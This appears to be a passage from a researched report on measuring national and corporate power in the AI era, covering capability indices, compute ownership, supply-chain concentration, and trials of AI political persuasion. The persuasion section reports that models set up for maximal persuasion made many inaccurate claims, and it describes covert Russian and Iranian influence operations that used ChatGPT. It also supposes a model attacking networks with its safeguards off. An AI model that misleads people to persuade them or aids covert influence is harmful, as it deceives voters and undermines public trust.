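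To calculate a state's score for a given year, one adds up each indicator across all states, divides the state's own figure by that total to get its share, and averages the six shares:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for an earlier edition, gives the example of a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076. The average is 0.031, so the state has about 3 per cent of the world's capabilities as the index defines them. About two-fifths of that score comes from the largest share, but the score alone doesn't show whether that share is for military personnel or urban population.

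A mistake in one indicator can greatly distort a country's score. A typing error in one edition listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when it had about 1 million. Correcting that number cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

The Correlates of War Project's codebook defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and distinguishes this from the material capabilities that the index measures. The project left out geography because the value of a location depends on which other state one has in mind. It also left out the quality of political institutions because this affects how well a state uses its resources rather than how many it has. The project wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do now, which favoured steel and excluded software.

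### Why the index misreads an economy built on chips

Steel shows the size of the problem. China made 960.8 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025 and the United States made 81.9 million, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025* (Jardim, 2026) gives world output as 1.85 billion tonnes, so China made 52 per cent of it and the United States 4.4 per cent. Because each indicator has a weight of one-sixth, steel alone would add 0.087 to China's score for that year and 0.007 to America's.

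The United States leads China in the machines that train and run AI, the reverse of their order in steel. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. If GPU cluster performance replaced steel in the index, it would add 0.125 to the American score and 0.025 to the Chinese one. China's lead of 0.079 on steel would become an American lead of 0.100 on computing. This would shift the gap between their total scores by about 0.18, on an index where the scores of all states add up to about 1.

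The swap is only an illustration, and steel still matters to a country that expects to have to replace lost ships and tanks. The computing figures are also less settled than the steel figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. This estimate covers chip ownership, while the other estimate covers the performance of clusters, and a company can use chips that it does not own.

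Energy consumption is a flawed indicator because, if two countries produce the same goods, the one with less efficient factories scores higher. It does at least capture data centres, which used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. Population is ambiguous too, since people produce things but also need food, housing and policing. For this reason, Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross indicators are misleading and that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. China looks weaker on this net measure than on gross indicators.

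These doubts predate the current AI boom. Tellis (2000) noted in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* that some aggregate indicators had classified the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a measure for AI modelled on air power. A country with many old aircraft may lose to one with fewer but newer ones, so measuring air power requires both the number of aircraft and their generation. For AI, they would measure a country's total computing capacity and count the frontier models (the most capable of their time) available to it, in the latest generation, in the last three and in all. They would also calculate what fraction of this the country controls itself.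 A country with 10 units of computing capacity, 6 of them rented from abroad, would score 0.4. They call these measures notional and have not yet calculated them for real countries.

AI models are harder to count than aircraft. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, counts 68 frontier models from the United States in 2025 and 79 from China. China may well have caught up, but the later sample contains 164 models, so its criteria for inclusion were probably looser. A simple count also gives the best model of the year the same weight as the fiftieth best.

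### Supplying force and commanding it

A company can have its own army, as the British East India Company did. Chartered in 1600, it fielded some 260,000 men, about twice as many as Britain's own army, according to ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The soldiers swore their oath to the Company, not the Crown. It paid them from the taxes it collected, and it ran its own courts and minted its own coins. In 1765 it won the right to tax Bengal, and it raised those taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. In Weber's terms, the Company had authority as well as power, since its troops and officials obeyed its orders.

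The CINC would probably have excluded this army entirely. The Correlates of War coders count only troops under a national government's command, and they usually leave out colonial forces with a separate administration, giving Indian troops under British command as an example. The Company also has no score of its own, because it was not a state.

No AI firm has anything comparable, but they supply products to people who command armed forces. OpenAI has worked with the defence company Anduril on countering enemy drones, and in 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Segal, the American military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In China, a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the transfer of AI to the People's Liberation Army, and Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party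 is in command.

In all these cases officers and politicians choose the targets. The firm's influence on a particular operation comes from what it has built into the product and from its ability to stop supplying it. That ability gives the firm more influence when it hosts the service in its own data centres, because it can then switch the service off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Anthropic, by contrast, cannot alter or shut down a model that the American military has already deployed, as the California court found, although it can refuse to provide the next one.

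| | Who orders its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The East India Company's army | The Company | The Company, until the British state took the army over |
| A model on a military's own systems | The military | Only the military, though the firm can withhold later versions |
| A service in a firm's data centres | The military, within limits the firm can enforce | The firm, and often the firm's home government |

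Smaller states are more exposed to withdrawal because they have fewer alternatives. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that American technology companies can increasingly coerce, influence or reward such states when those states decide whether to go to war. A company could revoke a service during a conflict or support the other side. Segal adds that firms could cut a weaker state off from data, computing or models in a dispute about tax or content moderation. Both describe what companies could do. Assessing how much power this gives a company over a particular government would require knowing what that government runs on the company's systems and how long it would take to switch to alternatives.

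The company may not have the final say either, since its home government can forbid it to supply a foreign customer. Britain eventually went further with the East India Company, taking over its territory and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. By then the Company had ruled much of India for a century. Money may help explain the delay. According to ThePrint, almost one in four members of the House of Commons in the 1770s was a shareholder or on the Company's payroll.

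### Offensive cyber capability

Supplying force is harder to distinguish from holding it in cyber attacks, because one AI system can be both the weapon and the operator. A firm also has its newest model before anyone else does. *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic was concerned that people could use Mythos for cyber attacks when it announced the model in April 2026, so it gave a group of organisations a preview so that they could test and improve their defences.

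The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can attack computer networks by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Suppose a firm's unreleased model broke into a well-protected range in every run, cheaply and without human help. An assessor would first need to know the test conditions. If the testers had turned off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network, the result would be good evidence of what the model can do to an undefended network. It would be weaker evidence about a bank or ministry whose security team might notice the intrusion and shut it down.

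It would also matter whether the firm had this capability before any government did. Intelligence agencies have long employed people who can break into well-protected networks, and they may have secret tools as good as such a model. But the firm could run its own model without the safeguards its customers face, and it would not need approval from a general or minister, as the use of a missile does. If attacks were cheap, their number would depend mainly on how much computing power the attacker could get, and no longer on how many experts it could hire.

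Such a model would give the firm a power base, in Dahl's sense, but not yet military power over anyone, because coercion also requires a threat and a demand. A company that threatened a ministry with an intrusion would be committing a crime, probably in the country where it has its offices and staff. Its home government could arrest its executives, and no AI firm has soldiers to protect them, as the East India Company did. More plausibly, the firm would gain military power if governments came to depend on it for attack and defence, so assessing that power requires knowing who else could supply them.

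### Market value, revenue and value added

Comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) mixes a stock with a flow. Market value is an amount at one moment, whereas GDP is an amount per year. Using monthly instead of annual GDP would make the company look twelve times as large relative to the country.

*NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%* (Swallow, 2024, updated June 2026) gives Nvidia's yearly revenue as $215.9 billion and its market value as above $4 trillion. Britain's GDP is also roughly $4 trillion a year, but this doesn't make the company as big as the British economy, because market value is a stock and GDP is a flow. Nvidia's revenue, which is at least a flow, is about 5 per cent of British GDP.

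Revenue still overstates a company's size relative to a country's GDP, because part of it goes to suppliers. GDP avoids double counting by adding up value added, which is what a producer earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. Suppose a manufacturer sells memory for $30 to a chip designer, who sells the finished chip for $100. Their revenues add up to $130, but their value added is only $100, with $30 from the manufacturer and $70 from the designer. If Nvidia also paid suppliers 30 per cent of its revenue (an assumption made for simplicity), its value added would be about $151 billion, or just under 4 per cent of British GDP. When a firm doesn't publish enough to work out its value added, revenue normally serves as an upper limit.

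These figures go out of date fast. In August 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). Four such quarters would total $385 billion, nearly 80 per cent more than the yearly figure above.

Market value has some bearing on economic power. A company with a high share price can raise cash by selling new shares, as Anthropic did in its listing, or use them to buy other companies. It could not sell all its shares at the current price, though, because so large a sale would drive the price down. A company's total market value is better compared with a country's national wealth than with its GDP.

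For many questions about AI, what an actor can spend this year matters more than its size. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, as Segal notes, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To match this, a government could raise taxes or borrow, whereas OpenAI has to get the money from customers or investors. Current spending on computers is therefore a poor guide to who could buy them in an emergency.

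Private investment is also an awkward basis for comparing countries because it leaves out government spending. CFR puts private AI investment in China at $9.3 billion in 2024, a twelfth of the American figure, but notes that the Chinese government has spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

### Who owns the computers and who uses them

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is the material resource most specific to AI. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100 chips by comparing their top speeds on one kind of arithmetic. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

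That is hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, since it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4 per cent between them. Stead and Hobbs's figure may be a share of the cloud market, of which the three companies have about 70 per cent, according to an estimate that Hammond-Errey cites. Cloud companies rent out all sorts of computing, so their share of cloud sales can differ from their share of AI chips.

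OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each developer was using in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI. The five leading developers, which include Meta's and SpaceX's AI divisions, used about 6 million in total. That was about 30% of the world's AI compute, which was around 20 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

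OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents it from Google, which is also a competitor, and Amazon. Crediting the same chips to both the owner and the tenant counts them twice. The owner has economic power over the tenant because it could refuse to renew the lease, but the tenant decides what to train and may be the owner's largest customer. How much power each side has depends largely on the contract, which sets the length of the lease and the grounds on which either side can end it. Owners have also become harder to distinguish from users, since SpaceX now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

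Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is an early sign of who will have compute a year or two later. Nvidia's accounts give a minimum for this spending across the industry. Of its $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue, $89 billion came from data centres, so customers were buying from this one supplier at a rate of more than $350 billion a year. Adding Nvidia's revenue to its customers' capital spending would count that money twice.

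Spending on data centres adds usable compute only once they have power. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American generator waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so it may find it easier to power the chips it can get.

### Using a network position to coerce

An actor can also have economic power far beyond its size if it controls something that others cannot do without. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states do this through economic networks. Many networks develop a few central hubs because it is convenient to use the same one as everyone else. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny adversaries access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from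 whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company whose system carries payment messages between banks, both to gather intelligence and to enforce sanctions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions law and American pressure.

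The chokepoint effect has been easier to observe in AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nvidia dominates the market for the advanced chips that China needs, but relies on Chinese minerals to make them. Each government therefore has to consider how the other could retaliate. A country with a small AI industry can also have leverage if it dominates the supply of one irreplaceable input.

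The theory mostly concerns states, but it helps explain why a company's market share can add more to its government's power than to its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the most advanced chips. ASML would like to sell them to China, but the Dutch government, often under American pressure, decides whether it may. An assessor who attributed China's difficulties to ASML's power would be crediting the wrong actor, although ASML can still use its position to set prices and choose which customers to supply first.

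### How concentrated is each layer?

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). One squares each participant's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market split equally among ten firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, though until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

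If Nvidia has 83 per cent of AI chip sales, it contributes 83² = 6,889 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A single rival making all the other sales would add 17² = 289, for a total of 7,178, while hundreds of tiny firms sharing those sales would add almost nothing. The index must lie between 6,889 and 7,178, equivalent to a market of about one and a half equal-sized firms. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share at about 86 per cent, which would raise the minimum to 7,396.

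Measured market concentration depends on which chips are counted. Analysts expected Nvidia to take more than a third of all semiconductor sales in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In that wider market, its share might add little more than 1,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The narrower market for AI chips is the right one to use for a company that wants to train a large model, since chips made for household appliances can't do that work.

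Akimitsu applied the index to the whole chain of inputs behind AI, from models down to minerals, using figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
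| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about a few companies monopolising AI models has focused on the wrong layer, because models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Concentration rises towards the physical inputs, where American antitrust authorities can do little because the suppliers are foreign firms or states.

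The general pattern is convincing, but some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of its activity in July 2026. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, most of whom presumably don't use OpenRouter, so the market for models is probably more concentrated than the score of 1,150 suggests. Several of the high scores also reflect only the leading share. For packaging and for the processing of rare earths, cobalt and graphite, the index is exactly the square of that share, because Akimitsu's method leaves out rivals whose individual shares the sources don't report.

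The table also switches from counting firms to counting countries partway down. China's 93 per cent share of graphite processing is split among many companies, so an index based on companies would be much lower. The choice matters greatly for models, where Akimitsu finds an index of around 490 when counting developers in 2025 and over 5,500 when counting countries in 2026. Treating a country as one participant makes sense if its government can direct the firms, as China's can with export licences. But then every layer should be counted by country, which shrinks the contrast between models and minerals. The scores for packaging and EUV machines don't have this problem, because each of those markets depends on one company.

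Even an accurate index doesn't show what buyers would do without their usual supplier. A firm can win a large market share because customers prefer its product, but they may be able to manage with the second-best one. Buyers of AI models often can, which helps explain why the Pentagon could risk losing Anthropic. TSMC's customers would find it much harder to replace its packaging.

A supplier that dominates a cheap input may have little power over the prices of products that use it. In Akimitsu's framework, the effect of an input's price on the cost of a product is proportional to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by only about 0.1 per cent. The danger is that the supplier stops selling altogether, because manufacturers that need gallium would then be unable to make the chip. Price data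 would therefore tend to understate the harm a cut-off could do.

How long that power lasts depends on how fast others can build a replacement. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 per cent of the processing, and it has about 1 per cent of cobalt reserves but does 79 per cent of the refining. Its dominance therefore comes mainly from refineries, which other countries could build. China's gallium supply looks particularly easy to replace. Gallium is a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western refiners handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They would need only to add recovery equipment to existing plants. The obstacle is price, since Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A government that guaranteed a price could probably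 weaken China's hold on gallium within a few years, whereas a new mine for cobalt or rare earths typically takes a decade or more from discovery to first production.

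## Measuring how far AI systems can persuade people on purpose

Researchers can study changes of opinion with experiments, which they can't do with invasions or export bans. Dahl's M depends on what people would have done anyway, which an assessor normally has to guess. In a randomised trial, the assessor can estimate this from a control group.

The trials described here test AI models instructed to persuade. Measuring a slant that a model has without such instructions requires different tests.

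### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers recruit several thousand people, usually through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then assigns participants to groups at random. One group has a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group usually chats with a model about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

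effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. Some researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

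Some trials report the change in an average rating, while others report the change in the percentage of people who support a policy or take an action. Both are given in "points", so they are easy to confuse. On a 100-point scale, an average rating rises by 10 points if everyone becomes slightly more favourable, or if a tenth of the participants swing from total opposition to total support. A change in the percentage of people is much easier to convert into votes.

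### The main results

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

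AI models shift people's views on candidates less than their views on policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures, probably because few voters had settled views on it.

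An earlier American study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, the chatbot also had no advantage over ordinary campaign advertisements. The researchers had told the model to listen, build rapport and show compassion, which later work suggests is a poor way for a chatbot to persuade people.

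The strongest evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared newer models with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

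The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters' persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still about 4 points larger.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect straight after | Effect later |
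|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36 to 42% of it left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | about 2,300 | Preference between candidates, 0–100 | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | Share supporting lower college fees | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
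| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 4,055, of whom 2,782 answered later | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

These trials used different models, countries and questions, but their results on persistence are roughly similar. A little over a third of AI's effect remains after a month, and about a seventh remains after most of a year. By then, the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Because some of AI's effect lasted so long, it is unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

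### What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

Larger models are more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute adds only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial, most expensive stage. The firms with the most compute therefore don't necessarily hold most of the power to persuade.

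The team also developed an inexpensive way to make chatbots more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. An actor with little money can therefore come fairly close to the leading firms in how persuasive its chatbot is, but not in how many people it reaches.

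Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to draw people out sympathetically as some canvassers do, worked less well than the simple instruction. That may explain why Chen and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot was only as persuasive as a video.

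AI's lead over expert debaters also seems to come from volume more than from any special insight into people. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the length of a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

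The instructions and training that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. In the 2025 trials, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

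False claims don't appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its false claims increased but its effect on opinion did not. But in the contest with experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stick to facts, yet the models arguing for right-leaning candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland still made more inaccurate claims than the others.

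An actor that cares about its reputation for accuracy may therefore have to give up some persuasive power that a less scrupulous actor could use. How much it gives up probably depends on the model, since some of the 2026 models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### From the trial to the election

Researchers pay participants to take part, so people who would close the window after ten seconds are largely absent from the data. Conversations in the contest with experts had a median length of 14 minutes, which is a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. In Lin and colleagues' study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Nature*'s press release, which a real campaign might hide. Concealment may matter less than expected, since Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that admitted to being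 an AI and one that claimed to be human.

Participants in these trials hear from only one side. Lin and colleagues' models persuaded people in favor of both Harris and Trump, so two campaigns with equally good models and equal access to voters might largely cancel each other out. Campaigns would also have good reason to warn voters about their opponents' chatbots, since warnings could make the chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions among people who thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also helps people resist.

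The gap between attitudes and actions is the best studied of these problems. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, under their own names and email addresses. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, so its influence extends beyond survey answers. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is close to zero. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although it still increased them.

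Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An assessor therefore needs evidence about attitudes to judge whether a firm could convert its opponents, and evidence about actions is more relevant to whether it could get sympathisers to vote. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and none of these trials observed anyone's vote.

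### What it costs to persuade someone

A campaign has to find people who will listen before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of doing both. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68 each. In their first experiment, about 5 people in every 100 were still persuaded after five weeks, so the cost per persuaded voter was:

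$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people a dollar to talk reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48. Almost all the money was spent on getting people's attention, so a free model would have saved only a dollar per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. The apparent cost advantage this gives chatbots depends heavily on a guess about how much of the advertisements' measured effect would survive in real life, where people skip or ignore them. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 per cent and whose lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, arguing that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and that experts tend to overestimate them. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. At 14 per cent, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded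 voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what it costs to get people's attention than of which method persuades voters more cheaply.

It also shows how hard it was to reach more people. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If all of the roughly 110,000 active American users on Prolific had taken part, they would have yielded about 5,500 votes. More persuasive models have appeared since. Doubling the persuasive effect would halve the cost per voter but would not make people more likely to click on the advertisement.

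### Campaigns in the field

Unlike experiments, real influence campaigns take place among people going about their lives, but they have no control group. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts originating in Russia and Iran that had used ChatGPT in covert campaigns. It did not identify who ultimately ran them.

The Russian operators set up a false think tank, the Social Research Center, whose Latin American employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news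 report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company that runs campaigns for hire.

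OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. It put the Iranian operation in Category 4 and the Russian one in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). In OpenAI's 2024 report, no operation rated above Category 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda*.

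That is a real increase in reach, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fake material was a minority of the work. The schools and the think tank's staff unknowingly did much of the rest. OpenAI also found that stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

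The operators' own records are a poor guide to their success. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked the model to find incidents they had not been involved in but could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. Even the Polish politician's response is ambiguous evidence of influence, because hostility to Bandera was common in Poland long before the school event in Peru. The Breakout Scale records who picked up a story but does not measure whether it changed what they said.

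OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own service, so a campaign that runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in such a report.

### Estimating influence at scale

To get from an effect in a trial to an effect on an election, an assessor can multiply four numbers:

votes = people reached × share exposed × average effect × share of the effect left at the decision

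"People reached" means everyone the actor could approach, such as the users of a chatbot. "Share exposed" is the fraction of them who actually have a persuasive conversation. Suppose an actor can reach 10 million users and 20 per cent of them are exposed. The conversation raises support for its candidate by 3 percentage points, and one third of that remains on election day. All of these inputs are invented:

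10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 20,000 votes

The 3 points here have to mean that 3 more people in every 100 would vote for the candidate. Lin and colleagues measured a 3-point rise on a 0–100 rating scale, which may produce more or fewer than 3 extra votes per 100 people, depending on how many were close to changing their minds.

We can find the weakest input by varying one at a time across the values that the evidence suggests:

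| Input varied | Low and high values | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 0.9% to 20% | 900 to 20,000 |
| Average effect | 2 to 12 points | 13,300 to 80,000 |
| Share of effect left | 14% to 42% | 8,400 to 25,200 |

The low value for exposure is the response to Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement, and the high value is the invented one. The top value for the average effect is generous because it comes from ratings of policies, not votes for candidates. Even so, exposure has the widest range. Its highest result is about 22 times its lowest, compared with 6 times for the effect and 3 times for persistence. Most research has measured the average effect, but a better estimate of exposure would improve the answer more.

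Exposure also depends on who the actor is. An outside campaign has to attract people's attention for each conversation. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and could in principle add political argument to conversations they started for other reasons, though it might lose some users if they noticed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

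The formula assumes that the other side does nothing. If a rival wins over 15,000 people in the same way, the net gain falls from 20,000 to 5,000. The net gain then has to be compared with the margin of victory. Twenty thousand votes could decide a close contest in a single region but would not change the result of a national election won by two million votes. A person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and a person who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one.

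### What user numbers imply

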